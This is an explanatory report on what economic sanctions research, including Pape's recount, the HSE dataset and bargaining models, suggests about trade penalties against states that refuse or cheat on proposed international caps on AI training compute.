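# Economic Sanctions Research and Trade Penalties Against States Outside AI Compute Limits

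## What trade penalties against AI holdouts would be asked to do

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that one or more governments place on another state for a political purpose. Researchers call the side imposing sanctions the sender and the state they are imposed on the target. A sender can stop buying a target's oil, refuse to sell it machine parts, freeze its assets abroad or shut its banks out of international payments. It can take these measures fully or partly, or threaten them without imposing them. Governments have used sanctions as an alternative to fighting since the First World War, and for about four decades political scientists and economists have collected cases to find out how often the target gives in.

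In the past few years, several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that governments agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, because they fear that much more capable systems would escape human control or fall into the wrong hands. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, and a compute limit caps the total. The limit is a proxy for the abilities of the finished system, which nobody can predict reliably before training. A developer can estimate the total FLOP before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the days they ran. Some states may refuse to sign such an agreement, and others may sign and cheat. Trade penalties are the usual proposal for dealing with both kinds of holdout, though so far these penalties have only been proposed.

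Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Some laws already set thresholds in FLOP. A developer whose training run crosses one takes on extra duties, such as notifying the government or sharing test results, but may still go ahead. The European Union's AI Act works this way, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

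No agreement that caps training compute is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China have held talks on AI, but the results concern other matters. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions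 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Other governments have been building something closer to a trade bloc. The United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report. Calls for actual limits have come mostly from researchers and people in the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded with tentative ideas for domestic rules.

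Nobody has sanctioned a state for exceeding a compute limit, so any estimate of whether it would work has to come from cases about other issues, such as apartheid, uranium enrichment or ozone-depleting chemicals. The American controls on chip exports to China since 2022 are the closest in subject, but they are meant to hold back a rival and are not meant to make it sign an agreement.

### Coercion and denial

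Proposals for AI agreements tend to list sanctions, export controls and import bans together, as if they differed only in strength. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) instead classifies economic pressure by what the sender wants to achieve. Its definitions are useful whether or not one accepts its main result, a recount that found 5 successes among 115 past cases where an earlier study had found 40.

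An economic sanction, in this scheme, lowers the target's overall economic welfare to make its government change its political behaviour. The harm can persuade the government directly that the issue is not worth the loss, or it can lead the population to press the government to concede or to overthrow it. Because the sanction is meant to hurt the whole economy, the natural measure of its severity is the national income lost over time.

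A trade war uses the same tools to get the sender better terms of trade. For example, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, while one over copyright infringement is part of a trade war. The outcome of a trade war is measured by the price the target gets or pays for the goods in question. Economic warfare aims to shrink the target's economic potential so that it can support less military power. It does not require anyone in the target government to change their mind, and its effect is measured by military production. Pape adds a special case of economic warfare, the strategic embargo, in which the sender withholds only particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in the adversary's forces. The standard example is the set of controls that Western governments coordinated against the Communist bloc through a committee known as CoCom.

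For AI, the important distinction is between coercion and denial. Coercion is economic pressure meant to make the target change a policy. Denial withholds a good so that the target cannot carry out the policy, whatever it decides. Sanctions in Pape's sense are coercion, and the strategic embargo is denial. If a government announces that it will build a superhuman AI system and never gives up the ambition, but never obtains the chips, coercion has failed and denial has worked completely. If a general trade ban costs a country a tenth of its income while AI training continues in its data centres, the ban has done great damage without achieving anything that a compute limit needs.

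An embargo on chips for training AI also needs a different measure of success. These chips are a tiny part of most countries' imports, so an embargo would barely reduce national income, and a scholar who looked only for economic harm would rate it as a trivial sanction. To succeed, it has to change how many chips the holdout has.

Pape was arguing against the broader usage of David Baldwin, whose book *Economic Statecraft* set much of the agenda in the 1980s. Baldwin counted economic warfare, trade disputes and even the mere infliction of economic costs as sanctions that could succeed. Pape objected that the causes of success probably differ between these goals, and that if imposing costs counts as success, sanctions can't fail by definition. Both objections hold for AI. A coalition that imposed heavy costs on a holdout but didn't stop it from training its model would be wrong to call that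 a success. But Baldwin was right that economic pressure can be worthwhile even if the target concedes nothing, and chip denial is a clear example. Coercion and denial need to be evaluated separately, and most of the four decades of data are about coercion.

In practice, denial can also coerce. Pape notes that economic warfare coerces, if it does so at all, by convincing the target that its objectives have become unattainable. A government that cannot get chips may decide to join so that it can get some. It may equally decide to build its own chip industry, in which case the embargo has strengthened the policy it was supposed to weaken.

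### What the proposals would do to outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text, a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers hold that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. The cap is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose it because better algorithms keep raising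 what a given amount of computing can produce.

The draft treaty would set a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to states outside it. Members could sell non-AI chips made on processes of 28 nanometres or finer, and the machines that make them, only if the treaty's technical body authorised and tracked the sales. A coalition that refused authorisation would be withholding components for ordinary electronics, and its embargo would start to resemble a broad sanction. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips through the cloud, though the drafters mention cutting that off too.

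Penalties come at a later stage. If the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, finds a member in violation, it can demand that the member give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also permits "protective actions" against members and outsiders alike, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on facilities. Except in emergencies, states should first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A holdout under sanctions would therefore know that force could come next, which complicates any comparison with past cases in which trade measures carried no threat of bombing.

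In a post on states outside the treaty, MIRI also proposes import bans on AI services developed in non-member countries. MIRI argues that firms that skip safety rules and monitoring could otherwise undercut firms that bear the cost, and that the disadvantaged firms would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the treaty. It pairs the bans with inducements, including access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

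Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, costing about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the treaty's cap of 10^24. On the same assumptions, and ignoring losses from wiring more chips together, a thousand H100s would reach the cap in about twelve days. At that price they would cost some $31 million, which almost any government could afford, but they would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. An embargo that lets through an occasional shipment might therefore keep a small state far from the frontier but fail to keep it under the cap. Whether that failure matters depends on how dangerous a 10^24 FLOP run has become by then, and the treaty's drafters treat the cap as a guess with some safety margin built in.

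Time is the other difficulty. Pape records that in December 1990 Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who ran the best-known study of sanctions, told the US Congress that history suggested sanctions would take one to two years to prevail against Iraq. The MIRI draft gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify. A sanction that needs a year to work can still stop a government from buying chips, building power lines and hiring staff, but it cannot stop a training run that is already half finished.

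A proposal for middle powers, published in late 2025, assumes the superpowers are unlikely to lead. Smaller states would form the coalition themselves, and the agreement would take effect once members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. Members would apply comprehensive export controls on AI-relevant hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from outside. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would raise the penalties in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. They would all act at the same time so that the whole coalition absorbed any retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The plan is meant to complement a verification scheme like MIRI's, mainly by adding pressure to join it.

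Belfield's scheme is milder and modeled on nuclear institutions. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites, would certify national rules on frontier AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states with certified rules import the most advanced chips. This is a licensing regime with no fixed ceiling on training. Belfield thinks it could work because the chip industry is so concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. He acknowledges that the scheme loses much of its point if frontier training stops depending on huge concentrations of computing power.

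In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps on the computation used to train an AI system and on the rate at which it may run. He would enforce the caps by law and by security features inside the chips, relying on the handful of companies that make the hardware. He would also impose export controls on states that do not sign on.

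The table sorts the measures by the job they would do.

| Measure against a holdout | Who proposes it | Strategy in Pape's terms | It has worked if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Scher and colleagues; the middle-powers plan; Aguirre | Strategic embargo (denial) | the holdout cannot assemble enough chips for a run above the cap |
| Selling chips only to states that accept inspection or certified rules | Belfield; Scher and colleagues | Strategic embargo with a way out (denial and coercion) | the state accepts the terms, or goes without |
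| Banning imports of its AI services | MIRI; the middle-powers plan | Closest to a trade war | members' firms keep their market and the holdout's developers lose income |
| General sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, isolation | Scher and colleagues; the middle-powers plan | Economic sanction (coercion) | the government joins, or stops the training |

The import ban fits the scheme worst. It would serve a commercial purpose by protecting members' companies, but its designers also want it to get the outsider to join. Environmental treaties have used trade clauses against non-members for the same two purposes.

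All of these proposals rely on historical precedent. Scher and colleagues cite CoCom, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear export rules to show that governments can adopt such measures, but state that precedent does not show the measures will be effective. They also concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI post is less cautious and presents North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with defiant states.

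### Four kinds of holdout

Holdouts differ so much that an average across them would mislead. Four kinds cover most of what the proposals worry about.

A small state with few chips buys all its hardware abroad and has no frontier developer of its own. Refusing to sell it hardware could therefore be most of what is needed, subject to the thousand-chip problem. But MIRI warns that researchers could move to such a state, and that companies or governments inside the treaty could quietly place forbidden work there, and denying it chips would not prevent either. Treaty members might ask this holdout only to sign and accept a few inspections. It may be refusing because of the cost of monitoring, which richer members could pay.

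A chip embargo would have little immediate effect on an ally of the coalition's leading members that already runs large data centres. Chips last only a few years in service, so the embargo would eventually reduce the ally's computing power, but until then the coalition would have to change the government's mind. MIRI expects that to be manageable, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. That trade also makes sanctions expensive for the country imposing them. Some allies are also essential to the chip supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI processors. The coalition could not maintain an effective embargo if either government stayed out.

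A rival frontier power is a holdout that trains leading models, owns many chips and can make at least some of its own. China facing an American-led coalition is the obvious case, though the roles could be reversed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their treaty makes both powers founders, which avoids the hardest case at the start by assuming that both join, but leaves it unresolved if one later breaks the treaty. The executive council acts by consensus, so as the treaty is drafted, a founder accused of cheating could apparently block a call for sanctions against itself, and the other would have to act alone. Denying chips also works less well against a state with its own chip industry, though how much less is disputed. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, Bessent said that China was ordering few of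 the Nvidia chips it could still license because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind.

When a coalition of smaller states penalizes a superpower, the target has the larger economy and the stronger army, the reverse of the usual case. A coalition that only just met the middle-powers plan's threshold of 20% of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States at market exchange rates. Acting in unison is supposed to make up for this, but a superpower can deal with members separately, offering one a better deal and threatening another. The plan accepts that even complete economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, and it relies on acting early.

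The coalition would mostly be practising deterrence against the small state, trying to keep its government from starting something. It would be attempting compellence against a frontier power or a superpower with training under way, trying to make the government stop and give up an advantage it already has. Deterrence can also succeed through the threat of sanctions alone, and such successes are easy to overlook when researchers count only imposed sanctions.

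Scher and colleagues are confident that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, with sanctions in reserve for reluctant ones. The middle-powers drafters think a coalition can grow until the last holdouts face ruinous isolation. Both predictions are about how governments respond to economic pressure, and they can be tested against more than a thousand recorded episodes. The questions are how often such pressure has changed a government's policy, and what the senders, targets and demands had in common when it did.

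## Counting successes among imposed sanctions

Most arguments about whether sanctions work start from the finding that they succeed about a third of the time. The figure comes from the study by Hufbauer and Schott, who began collecting cases in 1982. Kimberly Ann Elliott and later Barbara Oegg joined them, and other researchers call the collection the HSE dataset. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) covers 174 episodes, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some episodes had several targets or changed purpose halfway, so the statistics use 204 observations.

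The dataset includes an episode if a government deliberately cut, or threatened to cut, its normal trade or finance with another state in order to change that state's political behaviour. It excludes ordinary trade bargaining and export controls that only keep weapons and their ingredients from a buyer, and the team mostly does not score whether such controls kept the goods out. An embargo on AI chips meant only to deny access to them would therefore fall outside the dataset. The main exceptions are CoCom and its counterpart for China, which the team includes because Washington also wanted to damage the Communist economies. The team scores CoCom as a failure, although it thinks withholding critical technology did hold back particular Soviet weapons.

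### How a case gets its score

The team scores each observation from 1 to 4 on two measures. The first is the policy result: 1 if the sender failed, 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, 3 if the sender achieved part of its aim, and 4 if it achieved most or all of it. The second is what the sanctions contributed, as distinct from military action or the passage of time: 1 if they made things worse, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they contributed substantially, and 4 if they were decisive. The team multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both.

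In 1989 India partly closed its border with Nepal after Nepal bought anti-aircraft guns from China. Thirteen months later Nepal's king gave up power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. The team judges that India achieved part of its aim and that the sanctions contributed substantially, so the case scores 3 × 3 = 9, just enough to count as a success.

In 1948 India wanted Hyderabad, a Muslim-ruled state surrounded by Indian territory, to give up its claim to independence. India imposed financial and trade sanctions in July and sent in 24,000 troops in September, and Hyderabad's forces surrendered within four days. India got everything it had asked for, which earns a 4, but the sanctions contributed little to that result, which earns a 2. The product is 8, so the case counts as a failure.

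Calling the case a "failure" is reasonable as a verdict on the sanctions but misleading about the dispute, which the sender won outright. Across the dataset, senders achieved at least part of their aim in 54% of observations, but only 34% count as successes. In roughly 40 observations, then, the sender got some or all of what it wanted and the team gave the sanctions little credit.

The contribution mark is more subjective than the result mark. Two campaigns against South Africa both get a 4 for the result because apartheid ended. The team gives the UN's 32-year campaign a 2 for contribution, which makes it a failure with a score of 8, and gives the shorter campaign by the United States and the Commonwealth a 3, which makes it a success with a score of 12. This distinction is hard to defend if the two campaigns worked together. The team admits that these marks require considerable judgement,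 and relies on what earlier scholars concluded about each episode. It also describes a 3 for contribution as "substantial" in the chapter on method but "modest" in the conclusions.

Three political scientists, Jaleh Dashti-Gibson, Patricia Davis and Benjamin Radcliff, objected in 1997 to multiplying the marks for result and contribution. They argued that a statistical study should estimate the contribution of sanctions, so coders should not build their own guess about it into the outcome. Hufbauer and colleagues quote the objection and now run separate regressions on the result, the contribution and the combined score. They still use the combined score for their headline figures, arguing that policymakers want to know both whether they can get the outcome and whether sanctions will bring it about.

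### Results by goal

The team sorts the observations by what the sender wanted. A modest policy change, such as freeing a few prisoners or settling a claim over seized property, does not affect the target's government or military strength. Regime change covers toppling a leader and pressing for elections. Disrupting a military adventure means stopping a limited war or incursion in which the sender is not fighting. Military impairment means weakening an adversary's armed strength and includes attempts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The last category, other major policy change, includes demands to surrender territory or alter national security policy. The right-hand column gives the rates from the 1990 edition, as Pape reproduced them.

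| Sender's goal | Successes, 2007 edition | Success rate, 2007 | Success rate, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | 33% |
| Regime change (1990: destabilisation) | 25 of 80 | 31% | 52% |
| Disrupting military adventures | 4 of 19 | 21% | 33% |
| Military impairment | 9 of 29 | 31% | 20% |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | 25% |
| All goals | 70 of 204 | 34% | 34% |

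The overall rate was the same in both editions, but the rates for modest change and regime change nearly swapped. New cases from the 1990s account for some of this. The team also reclassified old cases, moving nuclear ones from modest change in 1990 to military impairment by 2007. It widened "destabilisation" to include pressure for democracy, so American pressure on Brazil over human rights in 1977, which it had counted as a modest success in 1990, became a failed attempt at regime change.

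Peter van Bergeijk, an economist who has worked on sanctions since the 1980s, worries about this kind of recoding. In *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* (2019), he cites a 2017 paper he wrote with Siddiquee and notes that updates to the data often come with new coding rules, so two versions can give different results even for a similar set of cases. According to van Bergeijk, findings about trade ties, the duration of sanctions and earlier relations between the two states do not depend on the edition. The success rates by goal do change between editions, and they rest on small numbers of cases, so one extra success among the 19 military adventures would raise the rate for that goal by five points.

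A single embargo can also appear under several goals. The sanctions on Iraq from 1990 count as a failure to get its army out of Kuwait, a failure to remove Saddam Hussein, and a success, scored 3 × 3, in keeping Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes. The team argues that the last was a success because the embargo deprived Iraq's government of money. The government changed few of its positions, so this is closer to denial than to coercion.

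### The recount

Pape re-examined the 40 episodes that the 1990 edition counted as successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. The usual alternative explanation was force. If the target held out for a long time under sanctions and conceded soon after a military threat, Pape credited the threat, unless the target's leaders had said otherwise at the time.

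Force decided 18 of the 40 cases. In six, the target lost a war, as did Hyderabad and Biafra, the breakaway region that Nigerian troops overran in 1970. In seven, the target backed down in the face of a superior military threat, and in five, a foreign-backed coup removed its government, as in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973. In another eight cases, the target made no real concession. For example, when the Arab oil producers stopped supplying the United States and the Netherlands in 1973, neither country changed its policy towards Israel, and the producers gave up. Six cases were commercial disputes, four of them about compensation for seized property. Pape called another three indeterminate.

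The five successes that remain are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British subjects in 1933, Canada agreed in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel after American and Canadian pressure. The fifth case is Nepal, but Pape doubted even that one, because the king fell in a domestic crisis over democracy and the quarrel with India was secondary.

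Five successes in 115 cases is a little over 4%. Pape also thought that 30 entries did not belong in the dataset because they were trade disputes, wartime blockades or duplicates. Without them the rate is 5 of 85, or 6%. Pape rechecked only the 40 claimed successes, so the recount could lower the total but not raise it. By 2007 the dataset counted the American campaign against apartheid, which was not among the 40, as a success.

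### Why targets resist

Pape gives three reasons for such a low rate, beginning with nationalism. Citizens of modern states will endure a great deal before they abandon what they see as the national interest, and foreign pressure tends to make even an unpopular ruler look like the country's defender. Sanctions hurt less than bombing, which did not turn the populations of North Korea, North Vietnam or Iraq against their governments.

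Governments also adapt to sanctions by rationing, conserving, finding substitutes, changing suppliers and smuggling, and the states imposing sanctions never foresee all of it. Britain depended more on imported food in each successive great war from Napoleon to Hitler, but its enemies' blockades never starved it into surrender, because it got better at managing shortages faster than its dependence grew.

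Finally, rulers pass the costs of sanctions on to people who cannot threaten them. White-ruled Rhodesia faced UN sanctions from 1965, and black Rhodesians' incomes fell while white living standards rose.

If this account is right, heavier damage should not produce many more concessions, and Pape tested this on the 85 cases. Even when he counted doubtful cases as full successes, two of the eight targets that lost at least 4.6% of national income gave way, as did five of the other 77. The two were Nepal and Lesotho, the least damaged of the eight. Iraq lost 48% of its income for more than five years without yielding. Waiting longer does not seem to help either. In the eight cases that were clear successes or too close to call, the target gave way after 14 months on average, while the cases settled by force had lasted 30 months.

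Pape's argument concerns economic pain, and some parts of it apply better than others to a compute limit. Nationalism would work against the coalition wherever a government had presented its AI programme as a national achievement, but a population's readiness to make sacrifices doesn't help a laboratory that can't get hardware. Substitution matters for denial as much as for coercion, because a holdout may build its own chips or get more out of the ones it has. A government under a chip embargo could also shift the burden to its universities and ordinary businesses by taking their processors for the one training run that the coalition wanted to prevent.

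### Contribution or cause

Elliott (1998), in *The Sanctions Glass*, replied in the same journal that Pape had misread the purpose of the study, which was to ask whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes that senders wanted, not to show that sanctions caused them. Pape (1998), in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, stood by his original findings. Of the 35 successes that Pape had rejected, the 2007 edition lowered only Hyderabad, a French dispute with Tunisia in 1964 and the Brazilian case to scores below 9.

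Both sides can agree on what happened and still score a case differently. Rhodesia's white government gave up power in 1979 after 14 years of sanctions and a growing guerrilla war. Pape points out that sanctions had little effect on the economy for the first ten years, and that the government sought terms only after the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues count the case as a success at 4 × 3, a score that allows for the war having contributed too. Under Pape's rule, sanctions get no credit if force better explains the outcome.

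Pape's 35 objections fall into three groups. In 11 cases, the disagreement is over whether the target gave way at all: the eight without concessions, two of the trade disputes, and Canada's 1977 demand for limits on what Europe and Japan did with Canadian uranium. In four more trade disputes, Pape accepts that the pressure worked but denies that it was a sanction. In the remaining 20, the target did lose or concede, and the two sides disagree about how much credit sanctions deserve when armies, guerrillas or plotters were also at work. If Pape is right about the 11 and the team is right about the rest, 29 of the 115 cases are successes, or 25%. If Pape is right about everything except the four trade disputes, the rate is 8%. Most of the gap between "a third" and "almost never" therefore comes from the 20 cases of shared credit.

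Some disputes over whether sanctions deserve credit are about facts. In November 1956, after Britain and France had invaded Egypt, the United States blocked Britain's access to dollar credits, and both countries accepted a ceasefire. The team attributes the ceasefire to the threat to the pound. Pape attributes it to a Soviet nuclear ultimatum, and cites a secret telegram of 7 November in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told President Eisenhower of the risk of a major war and did not mention money. But Eden was writing to the man applying the financial pressure, so the omission proves little. The dispute over Greece in 1925 looks easier to settle. After Greek troops entered Bulgaria, the League of Nations considered sanctions, rejected them and chose a show of naval force, yet the team gives the case the maximum score of 16.

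The right rule for a compute limit depends on what the coalition would be prepared to do. MIRI's draft treaty keeps sabotage and military strikes in reserve, so cases in which sanctions and force worked together are relevant to it. Coups and conquests are still a poor guide, since the treaty is meant to leave the holdout's government in place. Pape's count suits a coalition that has ruled out force, or a coalition of smaller states facing a superpower. Hufbauer and colleagues themselves warn presidents not to rely on sanctions alone to achieve their declared aims.

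### Is stopping frontier training a modest demand?

Advocates and sceptics of a compute limit both have reason to argue over whether it counts as a modest or a major demand, because success rates of 51% for modest demands and about 30% for major ones would support quite different policies.

A limit on AI training could count as a "modest" demand, a term the team reserves for demands that do not threaten the target's government or its military capabilities. The limit would not take territory or remove a ruler, and the country could still use any AI system trained below the cap. It resembles rules that states already accept for dangerous industries. The nearest precedent in the dataset may be the Canadian case, in which a supplier of a strategic material asked its customers to accept conditions on how they used it. The team classes that case as modest change and scores it 3 × 3 for both Europe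 and Japan. Pape agrees that pressure works best on minor issues, and wrote in 1997 that an oil boycott could plausibly make Libya surrender the men suspected of bombing an airliner over Scotland. Libya later handed them over, and the team scores the UN's campaign, also a modest case, as a success at 4 × 3.

In the Canadian case, Pape found no evidence that Europe or Japan had ever passed on Canadian uranium, so their promise not to may have changed nothing. Many small states would be in the same position if they signed a compute limit. Their signatures would look like successes but would be little evidence of how sanctions affect governments that want to train a large model.

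The team may count a goal as major if the target takes the issue more seriously than the sender does, even when the sender thinks the goal small. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the military balance would see a cap on training as a cap on its future power. The team's treatment of nuclear programmes also supports counting such a cap as a major goal. Between editions, the team moved demands that a country give up a bomb it has not yet built from "modest change" to "military impairment". American and Chinese inspections would also be a security issue for any government with secrets in its data centres.

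The coalition's case for the limit makes it even harder to defend calling the demand "modest." Its members would be saying publicly that frontier AI could become the most powerful technology anyone has built, so they could hardly expect a rival to treat giving it up as a minor concession.

One serious reply is that a government that gives up nuclear weapons loses something it believes would protect it, while a holdout that came to share MIRI's fears about superhuman AI would lose very little by stopping. Its main remaining worry would be that others might cheat. How much the sanctions demand therefore depends on whether the target's leaders accept the danger. Sanctions do nothing to persuade them of it, and may make them suspect that the warnings are a pretext.

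The evidence so far suggests that demanding that a state already training frontier models accept compute limits should be classed as a major goal, most naturally as military impairment. No leading power has agreed to a cap on the ground that it would be safer with one, and in November Washington and Beijing were discussing AI partly as a matter of military operations. The goal is "modest" when a small state with no frontier developer is asked only to sign an agreement and admit inspectors. An ally with large data centres falls in between, and its stated reasons for refusing would be the best guide to classifying the demand.

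The 31% success rate for military impairment overstates what sanctions achieve on their own. Seven of the nine successes, including those in the two world wars and the Falklands War, came alongside covert or military action. Sanctions succeeded in only two of the 15 observations in which the sender took no such action, when the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear plans in the 1970s. Both were American allies, and Pape does not count Taiwan as a success because it kept reprocessing fuel after promising to stop.

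A demand can also change category while its wording stays the same. A cap of 10^24 FLOP rules out little that a small state would want today, but as algorithms improve, a slightly larger run might one day yield a system with real military value. A government that signed when the cap ruled out nothing it wanted would then be giving up something valuable, and the same inspectors and penalties would have to deter it when it had much more reason to cheat.

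## Bargaining models of when a target gives way

Most sanctions researchers use a bargaining model to explain how a target government decides whether to concede. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) sets out the sequence that nearly all such models share. The sender threatens to cut off some trade or finance unless the target changes a policy. The target complies or refuses. If it refuses, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions, which harm both sides.

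### The concession inequality

A target that gives way loses V, the value of the disputed policy. It also loses R, whatever it will forfeit in later disputes because other governments have seen it yield. If it holds out, it pays C_T, the cost of the sanctions for as long as it expects them to last. It concedes when

C_T > V + R

Before sanctions begin, the target also has to estimate how likely the sender is to impose them. If its leaders see a one-in-four chance of sanctions that would cost $100 billion, the expected cost is only about $25 billion.

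The sender follows through when its own cost, C_S, is lower than its expected gain. A sender that cares only about concessions should back down if it is sure the target will hold out, and the target knows this. The threat is then credible only if the sender gains something else by acting, such as a reputation for keeping its word or damage to a rival. Denying AI chips is itself a gain for the sender, so a holdout would have little reason to doubt the threat of an embargo. But it might well doubt that the embargo would end once it signed. A licensing scheme like Belfield's, which sells chips to any state with certified rules, partly addresses that doubt.

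If both sides know all these quantities and can split the disputed issue in any proportion, sanctions never happen. Either the target's stake is too high and the sender makes no threat, or the target gives way at once. Governments do impose sanctions, and theorists explain this with the three reasons James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational governments go to war. Each side may hide how much it would endure, neither may be able to bind itself to a deal, or the issue may be impossible to divide. All three could arise over a compute limit. Only the holdout knows how much it values frontier AI. It cannot be sure that the coalition won't lower the cap after the holdout signs. The cap is a number, so the two sides could in principle meet halfway, but a coalition that thinks a larger run might kill everyone has little room to compromise.

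### Why imposed sanctions are the hard cases

In 1999 T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers presented a model in which the sender does not know how tough its target is. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) explain it in detail in *Talking to the Hand*. A tough target always refuses the demand and would never give in to sanctions, while a weak one would comply soon after they began. Weak targets sometimes bluff by refusing the demand too, because a sender that thinks its target is tough may back down. The sender sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage this bluffing.

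In a hypothetical example, suppose that half of 100 targets are weak. Winning is worth 11 units to the sender, and permanent sanctions would cost it 2. The disputed policy is worth 4 to a weak target and 15 to a tough one, and permanent sanctions would cost either of them 12. Sanctions that end early cost each side half as much. The two sides then settle into a pattern that neither can improve on alone, in which weak targets refuse one time in five and the sender punishes 40% of refusals. A weak target that bluffs has a 60% chance of keeping a policy worth 4 and a 40% chance of losing 6, which averages zero, the same as conceding at once.

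Forty of the 100 targets therefore concede to the threat, and 60 refuse, of which 10 are bluffing. The sender sanctions 24 of the 60 and takes no action against the other 36. Of the 24, the 4 weak ones give way and the 20 tough ones never do. The sender has won 44 of the 100 disputes, but a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report 4 successes in 24, or 17%. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe are not a fair sample of all cases.

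Morgan and Kobayashi write that in this model imposed sanctions cannot work more than half the time. With their payoffs, this limit holds as long as winning is worth at least as much to the sender as the combined cost of permanent and temporary sanctions. In the example, winning is worth 11 and the combined cost is 3. The more the sender cares about winning, the less often weak targets bluff, and the less often imposed sanctions succeed. A coalition that sincerely regarded frontier training as a danger to everyone could therefore get most states to comply through threats, even if the sanctions it imposed rarely worked.

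That is encouraging about the policy as a whole, but not about any state that has already refused. In the example, the chance that a target is weak falls from one in two to one in six once it refuses, so a coalition facing a holdout should expect the lower rate.

Even a complete list of threats would miss some cases. Drezner notes that a government may avoid a policy because it foresees sanctions, so nobody threatens it. Leaving out these cases makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. A sender may also make no threat because it expects to fail, and leaving out those cases makes economic pressure look stronger than it is.

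### The sanctions paradox

Iraq would not leave Kuwait under the most damaging sanctions of the century, but Israel gave way over a loan guarantee. In 1991 the United States refused to guarantee $10 billion of Israeli borrowing until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not agree, and officials in both countries think the American refusal cost his party the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the American terms that August.

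In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) attributes the difference to how much future conflict each government expected. A state that expects many more quarrels with the sender fears that a concession now will weaken it in all of them, so its R in the concession inequality is large. An ally expects few such quarrels and mostly weighs the immediate costs. Expecting conflict makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions, because weakening an adversary benefits it even if it wins no concession. It will therefore accept high costs to sanction an adversary, but it will threaten an ally only if the sanctions would hurt the ally much more than the sender. As a result, senders threaten adversaries more readily than allies, even though allies concede more.

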